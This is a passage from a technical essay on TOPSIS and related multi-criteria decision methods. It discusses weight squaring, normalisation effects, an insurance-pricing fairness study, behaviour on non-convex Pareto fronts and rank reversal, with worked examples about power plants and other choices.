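Normalisation isn't the only thing that alters a weight. TOPSIS multiplies each value by its weight before squaring the differences, so the weights enter the distance squared. Deng, Yeh and Willis (2000) proposed a different arrangement in *Inter-company comparison using modified TOPSIS with objective weights*. With $d_i$ for the normalised shortfall on criterion $i$, the two distances to the ideal are

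$$D^+_{\text{TOPSIS}} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 d_i^2}, \qquad D^+_{\text{modified}} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i d_i^2}$$

The distance to the nadir changes in the same way. The modified method is ordinary TOPSIS applied to the square roots of the weights, which brings the ratios between weights closer to 1. A 4-to-1 weighting in favor of cost therefore has the effect of a 2-to-1 weighting in ordinary TOPSIS. The two methods give the same result when the weights are equal.

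For the five designs with range normalisation, C ranks first at cost weights from 0.30 to 0.74 under the modified method, compared with 0.39 to 0.63 under the ordinary method. At a cost weight of 0.70, for example, the modified method selects C, while the ordinary method selects B. The modified method also makes the problem with vector normalisation slightly worse. With vector normalisation and a cost weight of 0.80, it selects E, which scores 0.873 against 0.872 for D.

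In *TOPSIS and Modified TOPSIS* (2021), Chakraborty compares the two methods on a textbook problem with six fellowship applicants and five criteria. The methods ranked the applicants differently for 70% of 126 sets of weights. Even when the stated weights are equal, vector normalisation gives these criteria very unequal effective weights. The first criterion, on which the applicants score between 590 and 700, gets 6% of the effective weight, and the fifth, on which they score between 4 and 10, gets 32%.

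Chakraborty also ranks the top 20 universities in the 2020 Times Higher Education table, whose publisher gives 30% each to teaching, research and citations, 7.5% to international outlook and 2.5% to income from industry. All the indicators are already scores out of 100, but some vary far more than others. Citation scores run only from 90.3 to 99.9, while industry income runs from 37.1 to 99.9. Multiplying each weight, or its square root for the modified method, by the range of the raw scores gives these effective weights:

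| Indicator | Stated weight | TOPSIS | Modified TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| Research | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| Citations | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| International outlook | 7.5% | 15% | 22% |
| Industry income | 2.5% | 8% | 21% |

Under the modified method, industry income has nearly twice the influence of citations, although its stated weight is one twelfth as large. This helps explain the rankings Chakraborty reports. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which scores 86.9 on industry income, rises from seventh under TOPSIS to third under the modified method. Yale, which scores 52.4, drops from eighth to eleventh.

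Chakraborty argues that squaring the weights is correct because a weight that multiplies the distance along one criterion must be squared when Pythagoras's theorem is used to combine distances along several. The conclusion states that the modified method squares the weights, but the paper's equations show the opposite. Susmaga and colleagues describe the weights as the side lengths of a box, with the ideal and nadir points at opposite corners. Weights of 0.8 on cost and 0.2 on emissions make the box four times as long as it is wide, so a full-range shortfall on cost counts as four times the distance of one on emissions.

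The argument is sound as geometry, but it assumes that people mean side lengths when they state weights. They may instead mean a rate of exchange, and TOPSIS doesn't trade at 4 to 1. Writing $u_i$ for the range-normalised value on criterion $i$, the rate at which TOPSIS trades cost against emissions is

$$\frac{w_1^2 \left[(1-u_1)/(D^+)^2 + u_1/(D^-)^2\right]}{w_2^2 \left[(1-u_2)/(D^+)^2 + u_2/(D^-)^2\right]}$$

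For a balanced solution such as C, which has the same value on both criteria, the brackets cancel and the rate is the ratio of the squared weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that is 16 to 1. Starting from C, TOPSIS would allow up to 6,400 extra tonnes a year for a saving of €100,000, or about €16 a tonne. A weighted sum with the same weights would give €62.50 a tonne. At C, the modified method's rate is 4 to 1, the stated ratio of the weights, so it is better than TOPSIS on this reading of weights. Away from balanced solutions, neither method's rate matches the stated ratio.

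Squaring the weights reduces the influence of the lowest-weighted criteria most. With stated weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, equal shortfalls on all four criteria contribute in the ratio 9 to 9 to 9 to 1, so the last criterion supplies 3.6% of the squared distance to the ideal instead of 10%. A recent study of insurance prices used these weights.

### Insurance prices with four objectives

In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) try to predict motor insurance claims accurately while treating men and women fairly. They use two public datasets. One has 100,000 third-party policies, for which they predict material damage claims. The other has 17,001 policies with claims from 2003 and 2004.

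They measure each pricing model in four ways:

- Accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of the gap between predicted and actual claims, with large gaps counting more.
- Group fairness is the ratio of women's average predicted premium to men's, ideally 1.
- Individual fairness is how sharply the premium changes between customers who are nearly alike. They divide the difference in premium between each customer and the most similar other customer by how dissimilar the two are, and take the 95th percentile.
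- Counterfactual fairness is the estimated difference in premium that gender makes for otherwise similar people, ideally 0. They split customers into small groups with similar characteristics, subtract the men's average premium from the women's in each, and take the median.

No existing model does best on all four. The orthogonal model removes from each customer characteristic the part that gender predicts, which brings the average premiums for men and women close together. The synthetic control model is trained on the average of each customer's actual claim and an estimate for a similar customer of the other gender. It does better on individual and counterfactual fairness. Boonen and colleagues combine the two models with a small neural network. Since the fairness measures don't have usable gradients, they use NSGA-II to search for the network's parameters, with a population of 50 over 25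 generations on the large dataset and 120 over 50 generations on the small one.

The search produces a Pareto front of pricing models, and TOPSIS with vector normalisation chooses one. The weights are 0.3 each for accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and 0.1 for counterfactual fairness. Boonen and colleagues say that such weights let regulators, insurers and actuaries "explicitly encode their priorities". Here are the published results for the large dataset, where the basic learning method is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees:

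| Pricing model | RMSE | Women's premium over men's | Individual fairness (lower is better) | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,398 | −19.96 |
| Omits gender | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,400 | 1.14 |
| Orthogonal | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391 | −6.17 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,363 | 1.25 |
| Barycentre | 461.32 | 0.889 | 1,368 | 4.82 |
| Synthetic control | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316 | 0.10 |
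| Chosen combination | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272 | −1.04 |

(The discrimination-free model averages the prices a customer would get as a man and as a woman. The barycentre model adjusts premiums so that both genders have the same distribution.)

The chosen combination is a sensible compromise. It beats the synthetic control model on accuracy and group fairness, and the orthogonal model on everything except group fairness. Its prediction error is 0.8% higher than that of the model that uses gender.

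Whether the weights encoded anyone's priorities is another matter. RMSE varies by only 1.5% across the table, while the effect of gender varies from almost nothing to about 20. Taking group fairness as the distance of the ratio from 1 and counterfactual fairness as the distance from 0, these seven models give the following effective weights:

| Objective | Stated weight | Range over norm | Effective weight |
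|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Group fairness | 30% | 0.579 | 62.4% |
| Individual fairness | 30% | 0.035 | 3.8% |
| Counterfactual fairness | 10% | 0.923 | 33.2% |

The stated weights make accuracy three times as important as counterfactual fairness, but under the effective weights it is only 1/56 as important. The model that uses gender has by far the largest gender effect, but removing that model doesn't correct the imbalance, since the ratio is then 1 to 63. To get the influence that the stated weights suggest under vector normalisation, the weights entered would have had to be about 86% for accuracy, 0.8% for group fairness, 13% for individual fairness and 0.2% for counterfactual fairness.

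This illustration uses seven finished models, whereas TOPSIS chose from the Pareto front. Boonen and colleagues plot the front but don't tabulate its values, and the effective weights there could be quite different. Among these seven models, the distortion doesn't change the winner, since the chosen combination ranks first with either normalisation.

Vector normalisation works particularly badly with RMSE. Much of the error comes from accidents that no model could predict, and this part appears in every row, like the €90 million of land in every plant's cost. Vector normalisation divides by the whole error, including this part. The result is the same whether an insurer cares a good deal about the remaining 1.5% or hardly at all.

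Boonen and colleagues found that the XGBoost fronts consistently contain a model with very poor accuracy and almost perfect scores on all three kinds of fairness. They interpret it as a collapsed model that charges every customer the same premium. Such a model is hard to dominate because it treats everyone identically, but it is useless for telling careful drivers from reckless ones.

If a constant model with perfect fairness scores is added to the seven in the table, TOPSIS with vector normalisation ranks it first unless its RMSE is above about 1,260, nearly three times that of the most accurate model. With range normalisation, it ranks first whatever its RMSE, because it has the best possible values on three criteria that together carry 70% of the stated weight. The combination that Boonen and colleagues report has an RMSE of 462.71, so TOPSIS evidently did not choose the constant model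 from the actual front. Perhaps the constant model's error was very large, or the model was not on the list that TOPSIS scored. Either way, an insurer shouldn't rely on the weights to exclude it. A limit on RMSE before scoring would exclude it directly, as a legal cap on emissions would exclude plant A.

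## Whether distance from the worst point improves the choice

With two criteria, measuring distance from the nadir makes TOPSIS behave much more like a weighted sum. It can reject compromises that compromise programming, which uses only distance to the ideal, would pick. To show that this happens even when the weights have the influence stakeholders intended, the calculations below use range normalisation, which makes stated and effective weights the same.

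### Mean and spread

As Susmaga and colleagues showed, with equal weights both TOPSIS distances depend only on the mean $M$ of a solution's range-normalised values $u_i$ and on their standard deviation $\sigma$, or spread. The reason is that the average of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. With $n$ criteria, each of weight $w$, the squared distance to the nadir is therefore $w^2 n\,(M^2 + \sigma^2)$. The shortfalls $1 - u_i$ have mean $1 - M$ and the same spread, so the squared distance to the ideal is $w^2 n\,[(1-M)^2 + \sigma^2]$. Dividing the second by the first leaves

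$$\left(\frac{D^+}{D^-}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{1 - 2M}{M^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The score rises as this ratio falls. If the mean is one half, the fraction is zero and the score is 0.5 whatever the spread. Otherwise, a larger spread moves the fraction towards zero and the score towards 0.5. TOPSIS therefore gives balanced solutions higher scores when the mean is above one half, and unbalanced solutions higher scores when it is below.

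With unequal weights the same formulas hold for a weighted mean and a weighted spread, in which each criterion counts in proportion to the square of its weight:

$$M_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 u_i}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 (u_i - M_w)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Susmaga and colleagues illustrate this with students graded in maths, biology and art, weighted in the ratio 0.5 to 0.6 to 1. Three of their students have a weighted mean of about 0.71 and three others about 0.29:

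| Maths | Biology | Art | Weighted mean | TOPSIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Even grades put a student first among the stronger students and last among the weaker ones. Szczęch and Susmaga (2025), in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS*, call a dislike of spread pessimistic, because it guards against a very low value somewhere, and a liking for spread optimistic, because it seeks a very high one. They point out that anyone who uses the ordinary score has to accept both attitudes. The score switches from one to the other at the halfway mean, which no stakeholder chose.

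### Straight and sagging fronts

With two criteria, the extreme points always normalise to (1, 0) and (0, 1), since the cheapest solution on the front is also the dirtiest, so both have a mean of one half. The shape of the front determines whether the solutions between them have higher or lower means.

Suppose the front is a straight line from plant A, which costs €100 million and emits 50,000 tonnes a year, to plant E, at €110 million and 10,000 tonnes. Every point on it has a mean of one half, so with equal weights every point scores 0.5 and TOPSIS offers no advice at all. If the company raises the weight on cost to 0.51, the results are:

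| Cost (million euros) | Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Distance to ideal | TOPSIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 50.0 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 102.5 | 40.0 | 0.389 | 0.508 |
| 104.8 | 30.8 | 0.353 | 0.501 |
| 107.5 | 20.0 | 0.402 | 0.492 |
| 110.0 | 10.0 | 0.510 | 0.490 |

TOPSIS picks plant A. If the company lowers the weight on cost to 0.49, TOPSIS picks plant E instead, which costs €10 million more and emits 40,000 tonnes less. A weighted sum also switches from A to E. The point nearest to the ideal hardly moves, with its cost rising from €104.8 million to €105.2 million and its emissions falling by 1,600 tonnes.

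If the front instead curves away from the ideal, a compromise plant might cost €106 million and emit 34,000 tonnes, or (0.4, 0.4) after normalisation. With equal weights, its distance from the ideal is 0.424, compared with 0.500 for A, but it scores only 0.4, while A and E both score 0.5. Under the general condition given by Opricovic and Tzeng, a solution farther from the ideal can still win if its distance from the nadir is larger by a greater ratio. Plant A meets this condition because it is 1.18 times as far from the ideal as the compromise plant but 1.77 times as far from the nadir.

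TOPSIS gives a balanced point $(m, m)$ a score of $m$ whatever the weights are, and it gives each extreme point a score equal to the weight on the criterion that point is best at. A weighted sum gives the same scores. A balanced point beats both extremes only if $m$ is larger than both weights, and since the weights sum to 1, $m$ must be more than one half.

### A proof for two criteria

The same limit applies to unbalanced points. A short derivation from the TOPSIS formulas shows that with two criteria, whatever the weights, TOPSIS never selects a point below the straight line joining the extreme points, meaning on the nadir's side, where $u_1 + u_2 < 1$. The derivation assumes that both extreme points are on the list and that the ideal and nadir come from the same front.

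We number the criteria so that $w_1 \ge w_2 > 0$. The extreme point (1, 0) is at distance $w_1$ from the nadir and $w_2$ from the ideal, so any point that beats or ties with it must have $D^-/D^+ \ge w_1/w_2$.

Take a point below the line. Since $u_1 + u_2 < 1$, we have $1 - u_1 > u_2$ and $1 - u_2 > u_1$, and therefore

$$(D^+)^2 = w_1^2(1-u_1)^2 + w_2^2(1-u_2)^2 > w_1^2 u_2^2 + w_2^2 u_1^2$$

Multiplying by $w_1^2$, and then using $w_1 \ge w_2$, gives

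$$w_1^2 (D^+)^2 > w_1^4 u_2^2 + w_1^2 w_2^2 u_1^2 \ge w_2^4 u_2^2 + w_1^2 w_2^2 u_1^2 = w_2^2 (D^-)^2$$

So $D^-/D^+ < w_1/w_2$, and the point ranks below (1, 0). If one weight is zero, the extreme point on the other criterion scores 1, and every point below the line scores less.

For a point on the line, the first inequality becomes an equality, but the second is strict unless the weights are equal or the point is (1, 0). On a straight front, TOPSIS therefore chooses an extreme point whenever the weights are unequal.

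Changing the normalisation doesn't help. Vector normalisation and the modified TOPSIS of Deng, Yeh and Willis both amount to range normalisation with different weights, and the proof holds for all weights. In the heating example, the hybrid's normalised values are 0.5 and 0.33, which add up to 0.83. A housing association using TOPSIS therefore wouldn't get the hybrid with any weights.

The proof doesn't carry over to three criteria, because the solution that is best on one criterion need not be worst on both of the others. Even when it is, the boundary is in a different place. Suppose a front has the extreme points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and a compromise at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With equal weights, a weighted sum picks the compromise, by 0.40 to 0.33. TOPSIS never picks it, whatever the weights, because the compromise always scores 0.4, while the extreme point on the most heavily weighted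 criterion always scores at least $1/(1+\sqrt{2})$, or 0.414. TOPSIS therefore favors compromises less than the weighted sum does in this example, but that doesn't establish a rule for fronts with three or more criteria.

### Is TOPSIS free of convexity limits?

As the hybrid showed, a weighted sum can miss points in a dent. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), this can't happen if the feasible set and all the objectives are convex. That condition fails in topology optimisation, where engineers decide how to distribute material within a structure. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls linear weighting problematic when the front's shape isn't known in advance, because linear weighting reaches only the extreme solutions if the front sags along its whole length.

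With two criteria, TOPSIS reaches only the extreme points of a front that is non-convex along its whole length, as the weighted sum does. Boonen and colleagues, who used TOPSIS to choose an insurance pricing model, write that traditional methods such as the weighted sum and the ε-constraint method often require a convex front, whereas TOPSIS "does not rely on such restrictive assumptions". For two criteria, this is wrong as a general claim about TOPSIS. The ε-constraint method, which optimises one criterion and puts limits on the rest, doesn't require a convex front. For example, if the housing association caps emissions at 60 tonnes and minimises cost, it gets the hybrid.

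Some of the claim survives. TOPSIS runs on a list of any shape, and NSGA-II can find solutions in a dent whether or not the final step will ever select them. TOPSIS can also select from a shallow dent that lies above the line between the extreme points. Suppose the company can choose A, E or one of these:

| Design | Cost (million euros) | Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Normalised values | TOPSIS score, equal weights |
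|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 101.0 | 30.0 | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.669 |
| Q | 105.0 | 14.0 | (0.50, 0.90) | 0.669 |
| R | 103.1 | 22.4 | (0.69, 0.69) | 0.690 |

R is in a dent in the front between P and Q. It beats P only if the company would pay more than €276 for each annual tonne saved, and beats Q only if the company would pay less than €226, so a weighted sum never selects it. TOPSIS selects R with equal weights.

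The rules differ a good deal in how deep a dent in the front can be before they stop choosing points in it. The next table gives the value that $m$ must exceed for a balanced point $(m, m)$ to win with equal weights, first against the two extreme points alone and then against P and Q.

| Rule | Against A and E | Against P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| TOPSIS | 0.50 | 0.67 |
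| Straight-line distance to the ideal | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Chebyshev distance to the ideal | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Against P and Q, TOPSIS improves on the weighted sum by about half as much as straight-line distance to the ideal does, and against the extreme points it doesn't improve on the weighted sum at all. Straight-line distance also has a limit, so it too relies on assumptions about shape.

The Chebyshev distance, which measures only the largest weighted shortfall, comes closest to justifying the claim. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to find decision rules, such as rules for classifying insurance customers by risk, that are fair both in how they treat people and in what happens to those people afterwards. For each pair of weights, they minimise the larger of the two weighted unfairness measures and break ties by the smaller sum. Repeating this for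 all weights recovers the whole front, including its non-convex parts. They then choose the rule on that front with the highest expected reward, so the final choice depends on a third objective and nobody has to weigh one kind of fairness against the other.

As with the hybrid, a company that values every tonne equally loses nothing when a rule passes over plants where the front curves inward. Going from A to the compromise plant at (0.4, 0.4) costs €375 for each annual tonne saved, while going from there to E costs only €167 per tonne. But such a company could use a weighted sum and state its price per tonne openly. People usually turn to an ideal point because they want a compromise, and on a front that curves inward, including the distance from the worst point keeps TOPSIS from choosing one.

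### What the second distance is good for

Distance from the nadir is a poor way for a cautious person to avoid bad outcomes, though that is the intuitive reason to use it. The nadir is bad on every criterion at once, so a solution can be far from it by being excellent on one criterion and the worst available on another. Plant A has the highest emissions on the front, yet with equal weights it is farther from the nadir than a plant at (0.7, 0.7). Someone who fears very high emissions needs a cap on them, or a rule based on the largest shortfall, such as the Chebyshev distance.

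The optimistic attitude suits some choices. A conservatoire that selects students by their grades may prefer one with outstanding marks in music and poor marks elsewhere to one who is mediocre throughout. But it would presumably want the same preference to hold among strong candidates, whereas TOPSIS favours the more even of two candidates with the same mean when that mean is above halfway.

A better defence is that the nadir can break ties. For equal weights the formulas give

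$$(D^-)^2 - (D^+)^2 = w^2 n\,(2M - 1)$$

so if two solutions are equally near to the ideal, the one farther from the nadir is the one with the higher mean. For example, a plant that costs €100.84 million and emits about 26,600 tonnes is exactly as near to the ideal as plant C, at €103 million and 22,000 tonnes. Its mean is 0.75 and C's is 0.70, and TOPSIS prefers it by 0.719 to 0.700. That is a reasonable way to settle the matter, since the total loss is smaller.

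Exact ties are rare among measured solutions, however, and TOPSIS uses the distance from the worst point in every comparison, not only to break ties. That distance can outweigh a clear difference in distance to the ideal, as it did with the compromise plant. An analyst who wants a tie-breaker can compare distances to the ideal first and look at the mean only if those distances are equal.

### Letting the user set the balance

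Another response is to keep both distances and let the user decide how much each counts. Kuo (2017), in *A modified TOPSIS with a different ranking index*, observes that the ordinary score can't do this, because weights on the two distances never change the ranking. The algebra is short. If $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to the nadir and $\beta$ the distance to the ideal, the score becomes

$$\frac{\alpha D^-}{\beta D^+ + \alpha D^-} = \frac{1}{1 + (\beta/\alpha)(D^+/D^-)}$$

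and the order of the solutions still depends only on $D^+/D^-$. Kuo instead treats the two distances as two new criteria, one to minimise and one to maximise, gives each a weight, and builds a new index from them. Kuo recommends it when there are more than two alternatives or when the relative importance of the distances matters.

A similar index, possibly simpler than Kuo's, is $\lambda D^- - (1-\lambda) D^+$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the distance from the nadir. With equal weights on cost and emissions, the compromise plant at (0.4, 0.4) beats A and E only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.26, so giving the two distances equal weight still selects an extreme point. The index makes the weight on each distance explicit, but a committee would have to decide how much it cares about distance from an imaginary plant that is bad on both cost and emissions. That is hardly easier than stating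 a price per tonne.

Szczęch and Susmaga work directly with the mean and spread, which are easier to explain. Their parameter $\varepsilon$ in effect replaces the spread $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\varepsilon$ in the distance formulas. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives ordinary TOPSIS. Larger values make spread matter less, until only the mean matters, and smaller values make spread matter more. The user can apply $\varepsilon$ to the usual score or to either distance alone.

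They try this on ten buses, rated on eight equally weighted measures of technical condition such as speed and oil consumption. One bus has a mean of 0.94 and a spread of 0.08, and another has 0.95 and 0.09. Ordinary TOPSIS puts the more even bus ahead by 0.904 to 0.903. The two tie at $\varepsilon = 2.3$, and the other bus leads when only the mean counts. (Szczęch and Susmaga describe that last version as equivalent to TOPSIS with Manhattan distance. This is true for equal weights, but otherwise their mean uses the squares of the weights and Manhattan distance doesn't.)

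Changing $\varepsilon$ in the usual score can't make a compromise win on a sagging front. The compromise plant has no spread, so it scores 0.4 at every setting of $\varepsilon$, and A and E have a mean of one half, so they always score 0.5. When $\varepsilon$ is applied to the distance to the ideal alone, the compromise plant wins if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.51, and A and E win if it is higher, so the user can choose between them by setting $\varepsilon$.

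Szczęch and Susmaga also offer versions that rank by the mean and use spread only to separate solutions with equal means. On a straight front with equal weights, the version modelled on distance to the ideal selects the middle, while the version modelled on the usual score still leaves every point tied. Neither version would select the compromise plant, because its mean is lower than A's. Szczęch and Susmaga suggest deciding first whether spread should count at all, then whether it should only break ties, and finally how strongly it should count.

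At low values of $\varepsilon$, improving a plant can lower its score, and their safeguard does not prevent this. It requires that only the ideal point get the highest possible score and only the nadir the lowest, and they find that the usual score meets this requirement for every positive $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, one of the settings they illustrate, a plant at (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.815 and a plant at (1.0, 0.8) scores 0.776. The second plant is cheaper and no dirtier, but it ranks lower because its two values are less even. With two equally weighted criteria, such a pair of plants exists for any setting below 1.

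Settings of 1 or more are safe, since the squared distance to the ideal is then a mixture of two quantities that an improvement can never increase:

$$(1-M)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left[(1-M)^2 + \sigma^2\right] + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)(1-M)^2$$

The same argument works for distance from the nadir, with $M$ in place of $1 - M$. These safe settings all reduce the influence of spread, so they suit a user who wants to move towards a weighted sum. A user who wants more balance than straight-line distance provides can raise $p$ in compromise programming, where improving a solution never worsens its score.

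## Whether the other points on the front should affect the choice

Adding a plant that nobody would build can change which plant TOPSIS recommends. This is an example of rank reversal, a change in the order of two solutions caused by adding or removing a third. According to *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS* (Shyur and Shih, 2024), Belton and Gear first identified rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process in 1983, and Triantaphyllou reported it for TOPSIS in 2000.

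### A sixth plant

Suppose the optimiser runs for longer and adds a design Z to the five plants, with a cost of €160 million and emissions of 9,000 tonnes a year. Z belongs on the front because it has the lowest emissions. But it costs €50 million more than E and saves only 1,000 tonnes, or €50,000 for each annual tonne, so nobody wants it. With equal weights and range normalisation, the results are:

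| Design | Cost, normalised | Emissions, normalised | Score with Z | Score without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.785 | 0.700 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.889 | 0.618 |
| E | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.884 | 0.500 |
| Z | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | – |

When Z is added, C falls from first to third, and E rises from joint last to just behind D. Z widens the gap between the lowest and highest costs from €10 million to €60 million, so each million counts for a sixth as much. The emissions range hardly changes. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a tonne of annual emissions was equivalent to €250 before Z was added and is equivalent to €1,463 afterwards.

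The top-ranked option depends on the cost of the unwanted plant, Z. If Z still emits 9,000 tonnes, C ranks first when Z costs less than about €117 million, D when it costs between €117 million and €165 million, and E when it costs more. A bidder or department that prefers E could therefore get it recommended by submitting a sufficiently expensive extra option.

Three other rules, all applied to the range-normalised values, have the same problem. With Z on the list and equal weights, the weighted sum switches from C to E, the straight-line distance to the ideal switches from C to D, and VIKOR returns D and E.

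### Two routes

An unchosen solution can change the winner by changing the normalisation or by moving the ideal and nadir points. Range normalisation combines these two effects, but we can separate them by keeping the old scale, on which €10 million and 40,000 tonnes each count as one unit. With Z on the list, the ideal point on that scale is (1, 1.025) and the nadir is (−5, 0). C stays first with 0.928, ahead of D with 0.899, so in this example C loses first place because of the new normalisation.

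In other cases, moving the reference points alone can change the choice. With equal weights, TOPSIS ranked the compromise plant, which costs €106 million and emits 34,000 tonnes, below both A and E. If Z is added and the old scale is kept, the compromise plant comes first with 0.862, ahead of A with 0.854 and E with 0.836. The nadir is now so far away that the three plants are at fairly similar distances from it, so their distances to the ideal affect the ranking more.

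Vector normalisation can change the winner even when neither reference point moves. Suppose the company puts two thirds of the weight on cost. Among the original five designs, E beats D by 0.873 to 0.872. If somebody enters A in the table twice, D beats E by 0.865 to 0.858. The duplicate adds A's squared values to the sums used to calculate the divisors. Because A has the highest emissions, the divisor for emissions rises by 24% and the divisor for cost by only 9%, which gives cost more influence.

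*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) lists such duplicates, or "clones", among the known causes of rank reversal. An evolutionary algorithm may return few exact copies, but it can return dozens of near-copies from one part of the front. Under vector normalisation, the choice then depends partly on which part of the front the algorithm happened to sample most densely. Range normalisation avoids this because it uses only the best and worst values of each criterion.

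### When the leader loses its place

Solution $x$ ranks above solution $y$ in TOPSIS when

$$D^-(x)\,D^+(y) - D^+(x)\,D^-(y) > 0$$

Shyur and Shih track the sign of this expression as a new alternative raises the best value of one criterion. Their example compares four fighter aircraft on speed, ferry range and payload, with equal weights. The second aircraft has the longest range, 2,700, and scores 0.586 to the fourth's 0.497. They then add a fifth aircraft and increase its range in steps. When that range reaches 2.6 times the old maximum, the fourth aircraft overtakes the second, which has lost most of the credit for its long range.

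With Manhattan distance the swap comes earlier, at 2.0 times the old maximum. With Chebyshev distance the second aircraft stays ahead of the fourth but ties with the third from the start, because that distance depends only on the largest difference. Shyur and Shih conclude that Chebyshev distance is too blunt for most problems of this kind.

Shih and colleagues study a similar case, in which two aircraft with scores of 0.3800 and 0.3776 swap ranks once an added aircraft's range is more than 1.2 times the previous maximum. They infer that reversal is likely only between solutions with nearly equal scores, and advise analysts to check for it when the top scores are that close. This understates the risk, because solutions with wider gaps can also swap. The scores in the earlier reversal were 0.586 and 0.497, and adding Z moved E above C even though E had scored 0.500 and C 0.700.

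A leader can also lose first place when its rival does better on the criterion that the newcomer stretches. Both papers say the leader is safe in that case, because the rival has more to lose. One counterexample, with range normalisation and equal weights, starts with A, E, a plant at €102 million and 16,000 tonnes, and another at €100.1 million and 22,000 tonnes. The cleaner of the last two leads the cheaper one by 0.824 to 0.802. Adding a plant that costs €98 million and emits 50,000 tonnes stretches the cost range, and the cheaper plant then takes first place by 0.757 to 0.747. The cleaner plant already had a sizeable shortfall on cost, and adding to a large shortfall increases its square more than adding the same amount to a small one.

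Adding a poor alternative can also reverse the order of two others. In an example from Costa and colleagues, ten alternatives are scored on performance, quality, sustainability and maturity, with equal weights. The fifth alternative leads the seventh by 0.712 to 0.618. When they add an eleventh, it finishes last with 0.072, but the seventh now leads the fifth by 0.721 to 0.712. The new alternative has the lowest performance and quality, which widens the range on both criteria. The fifth alternative has the highest values on both, so its lead over the others on them becomes smaller relative to the range.

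Nine of the ten other plants dominate the newcomer (Costa and colleagues say all of them do), and one would be enough to keep it off the front. If the analyst removes all the dominated alternatives first, the fifth wins with or without the newcomer. Filtering is therefore an easy way to protect against this type of reversal, but it doesn't help with Z, which no other plant dominates.

### How often it happens

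Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024), in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal*, simulated thirty versions of twelve decision methods. For methods that work from scores on criteria, as TOPSIS does, deleting the first- or last-ranked option caused more reversals than deleting one from the middle. This makes sense if the options at the ends of a ranking are more likely to have the best or worst value on a criterion.

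A 1998 simulation by Zanakis and colleagues found rank reversal less pronounced in TOPSIS than in the analytic hierarchy process, according to Shyur and Shih. Costa and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by Li and Abbas as evidence that methods prone to reversal are still widely used. None of these findings gives a rate that a company could apply to its own front, and a rate from random tables would depend heavily on how the researchers generated the tables.

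Testing the front at hand by deleting solutions one at a time is more useful. Under range normalisation, deleting a solution can change the ranking of the others only if it alone holds the best or worst value of a criterion, so $n$ criteria require at most $2n$ deletions. Among the original five plants, only A and E need to be tested. C stays first after either deletion, though deleting E lifts B above D. If Z is on the list, deleting it changes the winner, so the analyst should look at Z before trusting the result.

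### Why a computed front is more exposed

Chance partly decides which solutions appear on a computed front, whereas a committee comparing four machine tools from a catalogue knows why each one is there. NSGA-II uses random numbers, so two runs with different seeds can end at different extreme points. If one run stopped at E and the other found Z, the company would build C after the first and D after the second, even with the same weights.

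Running the algorithm for longer doesn't necessarily solve this problem. A longer run has more chances to find a solution that is slightly better on one criterion but far worse on another. NSGA-II tends to keep such a solution because no other solution dominates it and few are close to it. The insurance pricing model that charged everyone the same premium could widen the range of prediction error in the same way.

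With three or more criteria, the worst values are also hard to find. The traditional shortcut is a payoff table. The analyst optimises each criterion on its own, writes down the values of every criterion at each of those solutions, and takes the worst value in each column as the nadir. Suppose noise is a third criterion and the front consists of these plants:

| Plant | Cost (million euros) | Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Noise (decibels) |
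|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 108 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 107 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 111 | 12 | 42 |

The first three plants are the cheapest, cleanest and quietest, so they make up the payoff table, where the worst cost is €108 million. But plant 4 is also on the front and costs €111 million. With equal weights, plant 4 scores higher than plant 3 (0.557 to 0.547) when TOPSIS uses the true nadir, and plant 3 scores higher (0.491 to 0.490) when it uses the nadir from the payoff table.

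A payoff table can also give a nadir that is worse than the true one. Suppose another plant matches plant 3's 40 decibels but costs €130 million and is no cleaner. A solver that minimises only noise may return either plant. If it returns the other plant, the worst cost in the table becomes €130 million, even though plant 3 dominates that plant. The analyst can prevent this by minimising the other criteria among the solutions that tie for quietest. This doesn't fix the first error, because plant 4 isn't the best on any single criterion and the searches would still miss it.

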